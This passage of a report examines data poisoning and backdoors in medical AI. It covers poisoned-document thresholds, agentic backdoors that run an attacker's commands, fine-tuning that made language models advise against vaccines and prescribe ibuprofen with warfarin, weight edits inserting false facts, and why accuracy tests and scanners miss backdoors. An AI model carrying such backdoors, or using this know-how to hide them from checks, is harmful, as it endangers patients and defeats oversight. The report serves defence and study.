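The attack on the largest model needed only 250 poisoned documents, but would have needed about 5,400 if success depended on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate.

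Clean data may offer so little protection because examples without the trigger barely affect the rule tied to it, as with the trigger input added to the deterioration score. False text about vaccines is different because the dataset also contains accurate articles about them, which push the same predictions back towards the truth.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this distinction in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*. They fine-tuned general models on text subtly slanted in favour of a subject such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Training on 2,000 slanted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 slanted and 6,000 clean ones, and they concluded that the share of slanted examples mattered and the number did not. A comment on their post explains the disagreement with Souly and colleagues in much the same way as above,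 saying that clean examples counteract a broad change in behaviour but not a rule tied to a rare phrase. The comparison alone is not decisive, because 2,000 slanted examples may already have been more than enough.

When false medical text has no trigger, its share of the training data probably still matters, especially its share of the text about the targeted topic. Alber and colleagues' experiments cannot settle this because they did not hold the number of false articles fixed while adding clean text.

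### From gibberish to a subtle clinical error

Training a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the gibberish would alarm any clinician who saw it. A medical backdoor useful to an attacker might instead recommend the wrong dose for patients on one particular drug, in fluent and plausible prose. It would also have to survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not. Two 2026 experiments on general models suggest that harder behaviours need more poisoned data.

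*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model use a software tool in a way the user did not ask for. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up close to half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. As Souly and colleagues had found, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than in that earlier work. Clean examples also helped the attacker, because without enough of them the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent.

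Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then gave the models several further stages of clean training. The backdoored model would run the attacker's command on the user's computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, a 4-billion-weight model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the average was only 10.5%.

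They also trained models with less poison for the rare string, one at each level. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% at 0.1% poisoning to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Because the dataset size stayed the same, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the result does not show which one mattered. It does show that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

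The result depended heavily on how the documents presented the rule. Some were sample conversations in which the trigger appeared and the model responded with the command. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. With the folder-name trigger, the prose documents gave the 92.7% result and the conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but leaves a learned fact in place. Their experiment did not involve medical text, but if the same holds in medicine, a fake journal article or guideline would be more likely than a fake consultation to create a lasting backdoor.

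Applying the number to images is harder still. Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical case of 250 poisoned images among a million has the same number of poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues' successful attack on text. The reasoning about clean data does apply to an X-ray classifier, since X-rays without the trigger should not weaken a rule about X-rays with it. But the number required also depends on how easily the network can detect the trigger. Tamang needed only about 47 tiny images with a bright white square, whereas Feng and colleagues poisoned about 2,500 skin images to plant a faint trigger. Neither experiment held the number of poisoned images fixed while enlarging the clean set. Testing the assumption would require putting the same 250 poisoned X-rays into sets of, say, 10,000 and a million.

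### Poisoned fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more influence per example, because the dataset may contain only a thousand examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical advice in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They used 1,000 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III for training and another 200 for testing. For each note, they had GPT-4 write an honest answer and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order.

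The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, ordered unnecessary scans and added ibuprofen and warfarin to the prescription. Taken together, these two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of each model on honest or harmful answers. All the models in this selection are general-purpose except PMC-Llama, which is a medical model.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine: honest / poisoned training | Recommends the dangerous drug pair: honest / poisoned | Orders an ultrasound: honest / poisoned |
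|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 49.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 36.3% / 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 74.1% | 23.9% / 84.6% |

The poisoned models also produced justifications for their bad advice. One answer about vaccination explained how the vaccine might worsen the patient's existing illness, which is more persuasive than advising against it without a reason. Yang and colleagues also found outputs that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A hospital might not recognise such advice as sabotage, because recommendations from untampered models also varied widely. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient and Llama-2 70B for only 8%.

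This attack also needed no added trigger, since a question about vaccines or drugs was enough to bring out the harmful answer. Unlike the backdoors that need only 1% of the data to be poisoned, it required a large share. Harmful recommendations became more common as that share rose, and those for CT scans and X-rays levelled off only when it reached about 75%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the tasks. Another likely reason is that each unpoisoned answer to the same question counteracts the harmful ones. To reach such a share, an attacker would have to supply most of the fine-tuning set.

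On standard medical benchmarks the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored nearly as well as the honest ones:

| Poisoned task | MedQA: honest / poisoned | MedMCQA: honest / poisoned | PubMedQA: honest / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Tests | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

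The vaccine model's 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA and the drug model's 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA are larger than chance would usually produce. But a score of 69.9% looks unremarkable by itself, so a hospital could detect these drops only by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the poisoned data, which it would not normally have.

Fine-tuning data increasingly includes rationales, the written reasoning that leads to an answer, and attackers can poison these too. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, poisoned the rationales used to train small medical language models, again without a trigger. A reviewer who checks only the final answers in a dataset would miss this poisoning. But corrupted reasoning does not always lead to a corrupted answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found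 that general models trained to reason at length often detected an inconsistency partway through and returned to a sound argument before answering.

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious fine-tuning examples to make an open-weight model run an attacker's code, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), which puts the cost of implanting such a backdoor at under $100. Ten is far fewer than the 750 in *SilentCall*, but the two results may still be compatible, since a demonstration can count as a success without working 90% of the time, and an attacker who runs the fine-tuning can show the model the same ten examples repeatedly. Paxton-Fear's model was not a clinical one, but the low cost would matter in medicine too, because a person who uploads an altered copy of a medical model controls the whole fine-tuning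 process.

### Editing false facts into the weights

An attacker who has a trained model's weights can also change a particular fact the model has learned, without assembling a training set. Han, Nebelung and colleagues did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) by changing 1.1% of a model's weights.

The method relies on the way some layers of a language model store associations. When the model reads about insulin, its activations form a characteristic list of numbers, the key k. The layer multiplies the key by a table of weights W and produces a second list, the value v = Wk, which makes a continuation such as "treats high blood sugar" more probable. The attacker first searches for a different value v* that makes the false continuation probable, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar. In simplified form, the edit is then:

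W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Given insulin's key, k, the new table returns v*. A key that doesn't overlap with k gets the same value as before. For example, suppose each key has only two numbers, W is (2, 5), insulin's key is (1, 0) and aspirin's is (0, 1). The original values are then 2 for insulin and 5 for aspirin. To change insulin's value to −3, the attacker replaces W with (−3, 5), and aspirin's value stays at 5. Keys in a real model overlap somewhat, so an edit can affect related facts, and practical methods include a correction to limit this.

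Han and colleagues tested edits using 1,025 false biomedical statements. After the edits, the correct completion became less likely and the false one more likely, even when they reworded the prompt. The false fact also affected text on related questions. One edit presented nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. GPT-J, a general model, then wrote confidently about that use in several contexts. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general test of language quality would not have revealed the edit.

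In a separate experiment, the researchers altered Llama-3 8B, another general model, using 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The altered model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. This is not the attack's success rate, because some answers may already have been wrong or may have changed to something other than the attacker's choice. Direct editing inserted the false statements more reliably than fine-tuning on them did, and it disturbed unrelated answers less.

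Such an edit could spread as researchers share models. Clinical researchers often build on shared models such as GatorTron, which its developers trained on de-identified patient records, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer. Han and colleagues argue that when one group downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads it for others, a false fact in the original would pass into every later version. However, their test of persistence showed only that the false fact remained after unrelated questions in the same conversation. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the test does not show whether an edit would survive a hospital's own fine-tuning.

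## Why accuracy tests pass a poisoned model

A hospital usually checks a medical model by measuring its accuracy on cases with known answers. Most of the poisoned models described so far would pass this test. Tamang's X-ray classifier scored no worse on clean images after 1% poisoning, and scores on medical benchmarks did not distinguish the language models that Alber and colleagues had trained on false articles from clean ones. Accuracy is averaged over the whole test set, so errors confined to a few unusual cases barely change it.

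### Rare triggers in a large test set

Suppose a share ε of the test inputs contains the trigger. The measured accuracy A is then a weighted average:

A = (1 − ε) × A_ordinary + ε × A_triggered

When very few inputs contain the trigger, a model's performance on them barely affects its overall accuracy, however bad it is. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is right on 95% of ordinary scans and wrong on every scan with the trigger. If 1 in 100,000 scans has the trigger, the classifier's overall accuracy is 94.999%.

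Most test sets would not contain a triggered scan. The chance that m scans include at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is about 9.5% for 10,000 scans. If one is included and the model gets it wrong, measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than the standard error (the typical chance variation between test sets) of about 0.22 points.

Srivastava (2026) calculated in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a theoretical paper about AI models in general, that a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε random inputs to have a probability of 1 − η of including at least one trigger, where ε is the fraction of inputs that contain the trigger. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/ε inputs, or 300,000 scans in the example. The classifier would get about 15,000 of those wrong anyway, so the tester would have no reason to single out an error caused by the trigger.

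Choosing the inputs cleverly does not necessarily help. Srivastava considered the case where triggered inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs. Even a tester who chooses each input based on the earlier answers then has at most an m × ε chance of finding a triggered input in m attempts.

An accuracy test is even less likely to catch the poisoning if the trigger is a mark that only the attacker adds, because no scan in an honest test set carries the mark (ε = 0), however large the set is. If the attacker later adds the mark to 1% of the scans in clinical use, the model's accuracy there falls to about 94%, but the recorded test result is still 95%.

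### The rule of three

A test with no errors can also mislead. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that makes no errors in n cases probably has a true error rate below 3/n. This is because a model with error rate p gets all n cases right with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If a classifier catches pneumonia in all of 3,000 X-rays that show it, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

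The rule holds only for X-rays like those in the test, so the hospital must draw its test cases at random from the patients on whom it will use the model. Even then, the limit applies to the average over those patients. A classifier that misses every pneumonia X-ray containing the trigger can still meet the limit if fewer than 1 in 1,000 pneumonia X-rays contain the trigger. If the attacker adds the trigger only after the test, the limit does not apply to the triggered X-rays, because none of them could have been in the sample.

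### Errors in a small group of patients

An attack without a trigger can also go unnoticed if it affects only a small group of patients. Suppose a test set includes 1,000 patients with a disease, 10 of them from a group the attacker has targeted. The model's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, is still 90% for the other 990 but has fallen from 90% to 50% for the targeted group. The model detects 891 of the 990 and 5 of the 10, so overall sensitivity drops by 0.4 percentage points, to 89.6%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points, so testing an untampered model on a different 1,000 diseased patients would often change the result by more than the attack did.

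In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of attack on a pneumonia classifier trained on about 18,500 chest X-rays. They targeted 17 groups defined by sex and age, one at a time, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia cases in the training data as having no finding. The model generally performed worse on the targeted group, while its overall performance held up.

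When the researchers relabelled 75% of the cases in women, the model missed significantly more pneumonia in women, but its AUROC for them did not change significantly. The same happened with patients under 20. AUROC measures only how the model ranks patients. If poisoning lowers the scores of everyone in a group, their ranking can stay the same while more of the sick patients fall below the decision threshold.

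A hospital that noticed the gap might well mistake it for ordinary bias, since the same gap can arise when the training data include few patients from a group or when doctors have underdiagnosed that group. In a hypothetical case from Abtahi and colleagues, hospitals discover the sabotage only years later, when they review patient outcomes.

### What subgroup testing can catch

Measuring sensitivity separately for each group can expose such an attack if the tester checks the group it targets. In the example above, an untampered model would miss four or more of the ten patients only 1.3% of the time, while the poisoned model would do so 83% of the time. A tester could therefore treat four or more misses as a warning.

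A tester who does not know which group to suspect has to check many. With 50 groups of ten patients, an untampered model would set off at least one warning nearly half the time. Requiring six misses for a warning makes false warnings rare but cuts the chance of catching the attack to 38%. A subtler attack would be harder to catch. If the attacker had lowered the model's sensitivity for the group only to 80%, the model would miss four or more patients only 12% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues also had too few test images from patients over 80, about 50, to draw conclusions about that group.

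Comparing a group with the average can also miss harm. In the same experiment, the classifier originally did better on patients under 20 than on patients overall. After the researchers relabelled half of that group's pneumonia cases, the group's miss rate was still about 4 points below the overall rate. When they relabelled 75%, it was about 5 points above, though neither difference was statistically significant. An attacker who relabelled a share between those two would leave the group with an average miss rate, and a fairness audit would find no gap. To see the harm, the hospital would need results for the same group from an earlier, untampered version of the model.

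The targeted group may not match any category in the patient record. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied general models and chose some of their targets by grouping examples that a neural network treated as similar. On a standard photo dataset, 126 poisoned examples produced a 74% error rate in one such group, with little change elsewhere. A medical equivalent might be X-rays of slightly built patients taken on one type of portable scanner. An audit by age and sex would spread those patients across all its categories.

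Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some kinds of model cannot avoid this weakness. One kind classifies each new case by comparing it with the most similar cases in its training data. If an attacker mislabels a group of similar training cases, the model misclassifies new cases like them, because it uses no other data to classify them. Its answers for other cases stay the same.

### External validation, trial runs, stress tests and saliency maps

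If an insider at the developer mislabels the test set in the same way as the training set, the model's misses count as correct answers, and even a careful subgroup analysis will look normal. External validation, which tests the model on data from other hospitals, helps mainly because the attacker probably could not influence the people who labeled that data.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested their poisoned models on two external collections totalling more than 420,000 chest X-rays. They scored each targeted group by how steeply its miss rate rose, relative to the overall rate, as they relabelled more of its cases. A positive score means the attack harmed the group.

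| Targeted group | Score on the original test set (group's share of images) | Score on CheXpert (share) | Score on MIMIC (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 (41%) | 3.18 (41%) | 3.12 (46%) |
| Ages 60–80 | 2.54 (23%) | 2.45 (39%) | 2.41 (41%) |
| Ages 0–20 | 3.85 (8%) | −0.87 (under 1%) | −0.08 (under 1%) |

The harm to women and older patients carried over to the new hospitals, so external validation that reported results by group could have revealed it. The harm to young patients did not show up, because the external collections contained no children. External validation is even less useful against a trigger that only the attacker adds, since the other hospitals' images will not contain it.

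In a local trial, the hospital runs the model on its current patients but does not act on the results. This tests the installed copy with the hospital's own scanners and software. It could expose a trigger that is common there, such as the hospital's logo, or harm to a group missing from the developer's test set. It is no better at finding rare triggers. A three-month trial on 12,500 scans has a 12% chance of including a trigger that occurs in 1 of 100,000 scans. A missed cancer may also not come to light until after the trial ends.

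Stress tests change the inputs, for example by adding noise, blurring the image or rewording a note. These changes might set off an imprecise trigger by chance. For example, blending other photographs into the image often set off the first version of Feng and colleagues' faint trigger. A precise trigger is much harder to find this way, because a patch of nine grey pixels can take about 5 × 10²¹ different patterns, and a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10¹⁴ possibilities. Finding an input that acts like a trigger would not prove sabotage, because ordinary training can also produce trigger-like weaknesses, called natural backdoors.

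A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. If an X-ray contains a visible trigger, the map may highlight the trigger instead of the lungs, which would be strong evidence of tampering. On ordinary X-rays the map will probably look normal, because the units that detect the trigger can stay inactive without it, as they did in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model. Even when a trigger is present, the map may show no suspicious spot if the trigger is faint and spread over the whole image. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for explaining a suspicious error than for screening a new model.

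### A backdoor that no black-box test can find

The tests so far fail because triggers are rare or hard to guess, and a tester might hope to succeed with more effort. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some backdoors no realistic effort is enough. Their proof applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. A signature scheme has a secret key that creates signatures and a public key that can only check them. The argument runs as follows:

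1. The attacker starts with a normal trained classifier and adds a component that treats part of each input as a possible signature for the rest.
2. If the signature is invalid, the model gives the original classifier's answer. If it is valid, the added component changes the answer.
3. The attacker, who has the secret key, can make a small change to any input so that it contains a valid signature.
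4. Suppose a tester without the key could find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one.
5. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input.

The altered model has practically the same accuracy as the original on any test set. At a common level of security, forging a trigger would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10²² years at a billion scans a second. Even a hospital that discovered several triggered scans could not make a new one.

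The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem also assumes that the tester has only black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component from someone who can read the weights. That person might spot it but still could not trigger it.

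### Narrower results for testers who can read the weights

A second theorem in the same 2022 paper applies to testers with full white-box access, but it covers only very simple networks. These have a single hidden layer of random weights, and training changes only the output layer. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

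This white-box backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The attacker makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger the backdoor too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the key isn't even much of an advantage in the lattice-based version, since someone without it can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work better than the attacker's.

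In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the network, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how, which a company might do to protect trade secrets. The obfuscation used in the proof is far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

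Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for some deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell backdoored weights from honest ones. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that don't greatly magnify or shrink differences, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. Pixel values meet the last condition, but image classifiers normally fail the first because their first layer is trained. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very dissimilar inputs produce nearly the same output.

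Two papers from May 2026 study backdoors in standard image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves undetectability only in comparison with a copy of the model with added noise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) conjectures undetectability and includes biomedical images in its tests. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 points, which a hospital could notice if it had the original model for comparison.

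### Proposed replies to the theorems

One defence is for the developer to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, using random numbers the customer supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only if the customer knows how to specify the training, and a hospital usually buys a model because it lacks that expertise.

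Another defence is to average the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input. This can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise ruins the model's answers on ordinary inputs. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a chosen patient's, so that all the noisy copies give the same wrong result.

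*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposed removing backdoors without looking for them. It illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30 safely, a user picks a random number such as 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add 27 and 23. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 gains little, because the user rarely asks for that sum directly.

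The method works for addition because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for predictions whose correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees. The method might therefore work for a simple risk score. It does not yet apply to medical image models, because no such formula is known for connecting an X-ray's pixels to pneumonia.

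A more modest aim is to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this task for triggers chosen at random. They found that, with realistic computing power, detection is easier than learning the correct function from scratch, but impossible for classes of model rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

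### Why many real backdoors can still be found

The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. A backdoor triggered by a white square in the image, for example, is not protected by a cryptographic signature. The constructions also require control of the finished weights or the random numbers used in training, which a technician who adds poisoned X-rays to an archive does not have.

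*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels alone cannot provide this kind of protection. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model won't learn it either, and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four general language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one position, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, the models and the defender were both about 50% accurate, which is chance.

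The defender in this result already has white-box access and examples of the trigger, but a hospital checking a new model typically has no examples. Kaneko's proof is about working out the trigger rule rather than discovering that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

Even a backdoor that satisfies one of the theorems is hidden only from tests of the model itself. The developer's training logs, an original copy of the weights file or a saved scan that contains the trigger could still reveal it.

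## Checking the file and its origin

A downloaded model is usually a folder with several of these parts:

- the weights
- code that defines the architecture, meaning the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output
- configuration files, with settings such as the image size or the way to split text into tokens
- an adapter, which is a small set of changes to apply to another model's weights, or a learned prompt
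- a model card, which is the developer's description of the model

A downloaded model file can contain a program that attacks the hospital's computer when someone opens the file. A file that is harmless to the computer can still contain a model that gives wrong answers. A malware scanner checks only for the malicious program, so an X-ray classifier with a backdoor passes the scan.

A malicious program could replace the weights of other models on the same computer, and a poisoned model can attack the computer if it is able to run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on AI agents that write software, warns that poisoned datasets and model files can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. A hospital therefore has reason to restrict what a downloaded model can do, even if its files pass a scan.

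### Files that run code when opened

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, causes most of the security problems. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. To rebuild a table of weights, the instructions fetch a Python function that creates tables and call it with the right numbers. But they can fetch almost any function, including one that runs operating-system commands. An attacker's command can then run while the model is loading, before anyone uses it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the computer.

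The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this danger by storing only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The loading program copies the weights into memory without running any code from the file. A backdoor in the weights will still load. Some models also need Python code from the same folder, and that code can still be malicious.

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained a pickle file in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. Comparing the two figures does not show how fast pickle is disappearing, because the later study covered only repositories created in the previous year. Older models remain available, and publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it.

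A restricted loader opens pickle files but refuses any function not on an approved list. PyTorch, the main software library for building such models, now uses one by default. This loader could not load at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Some software turns the restriction off so that its models will load, which leaves a scanner as the user's main protection.

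A scanner reads the instructions without running them and looks for suspicious functions. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on a collection that included 706 harmless files:

| Scanner | What it flags | Files it could scan | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Functions on a list of dangerous ones | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, used by Hugging Face | Functions chosen with lists of both dangerous and safe ones | 97.5% | 25.4% |
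| Fickling | Any function not on a list of safe ones | 98.3% | 99.6% |

A warning that appears on a quarter of harmless files is easy to ignore. Scanners also miss attacks. None of the three scanners could scan files packaged so that the program that loads the model can read the instructions but a scanner can't.

The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, follows the instructions step by step and checks how each function is used. In a larger test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The malicious files used kinds of attack the researchers already knew about, so the result does not show how DITTO would handle a new kind.

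### Flaws in a medical imaging toolkit

MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging AI, has had several flaws of this kind. NIST's *CVE-2025-58757 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a function that automatically opened certain pickled data without any safeguard. vuln.today's *Monai CVE-2025-58756* (2025) covers another flaw, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. MONAI used the restricted loader in one part of its code but not when loading saved weights elsewhere, so a model downloaded from another site could run an attacker's program. The entry reports public exploit code but no active attacks.

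The developers fixed both problems in version 1.5.1, according to MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.1*. According to *What's new in 1.6.0*, they then replaced pickle with a plain-text format in one component and turned pickle off by default in another. But in September and October 2026, vuln.today listed more flaws. Several affect MONAI bundles, which are folders that combine a model's weights with its configuration and description. In versions up to 1.6.0, loading an attacker's bundle could run the attacker's code, and so could altered descriptive data in a bundle. Checking that the weights are in a safe format is therefore not enough. A hospital can reduce the risk by updating MONAI and first opening any new bundle on an isolated computer that holds no patient data.

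### Hashes and digital signatures

A hospital also needs to know that the files it received are the ones the developer released. In July 2026 an attacker broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its servers. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An intruder who gained control of a model's page could replace the model's weights without changing anything a visitor would notice.

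A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, makes such a replacement detectable. The common method SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. But if the hash appears only on the page that the attacker controls, the attacker can replace it too.

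A digital signature solves that problem by linking the hashes to a secret that the repository does not hold. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the first step below, and the rest follow the usual method for signing software:

1. The developer calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret.
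3. The hospital obtains the matching public key, or confirms the developer's identity, through a source it already trusts.
4. The hospital uses the public key to check the signature on the manifest.
5. The hospital calculates the hashes of the files it downloaded and compares them with the manifest.

A signature proves who released a model's files and that they have not changed since, but it does not rule out poisoning before the model was signed. Suppose a technician slips 47 poisoned X-rays into the training data for a university's pneumonia classifier, and the university signs the model without knowing. A hospital's signature check will fail if a thief later replaces the weights, but if nobody changes the files, the check will succeed and the hospital will install a model with the technician's backdoor in it. Google (2025) says that signing guarantees a trustworthy model only if nobody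 has compromised the training systems.

Tools for signing models are available but fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. The software works with models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). That June, the group introduced a common specification for signing models (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

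NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helps to lead the project, says Google's Kaggle repository is also adopting the specification. OpenSSF plans to let developers include details such as the sources of the training data, but the signature would prove only that the developer had made those statements.

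### Bills of materials and dataset records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. US law already requires one for the software in many medical devices. A bill of materials for an AI model would also name its base model and training datasets. If someone later found poisoned examples in a public dataset, a hospital could search these lists to see which of its models were trained on it.

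Public model pages rarely contain enough information for this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to create bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, most of them general language models.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
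| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zero is probably partly due to the tool, which may not recognise training details that some developers describe in ordinary prose. Two medical model families, BioMistral and MedGemma, were among those with the highest score, which was only 68.7 out of 100.

A dataset's name is also not enough to detect a change in it. A datasheet, a standard description of a dataset, covers matters such as why people collected the data, what it contains and how they cleaned it, according to the overview in *AID-RT*, a proposal for documenting radiotherapy models. To trace 47 altered labels, an investigator would also need a hash of each version of the dataset and a log of who edited it. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) reports that clinical datasets often come with incomplete histories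 and proposes that developers release a provenance file with the model card and datasheet. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) examines a September 2025 draft standard that also includes templates for describing datasets and models.

Developers of medical models vary widely in the information they supply. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* names the general model Gemma 3 as the base and lists the types of medical image used to train one component, including de-identified chest X-rays. A hospital can learn the model's origin from the card but can't use it to inspect the training images. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, offers a free model card template that covers training data and known risks, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reports. Such cards are not yet in wide use, according to *Requirements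 and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European study of clinical practice.

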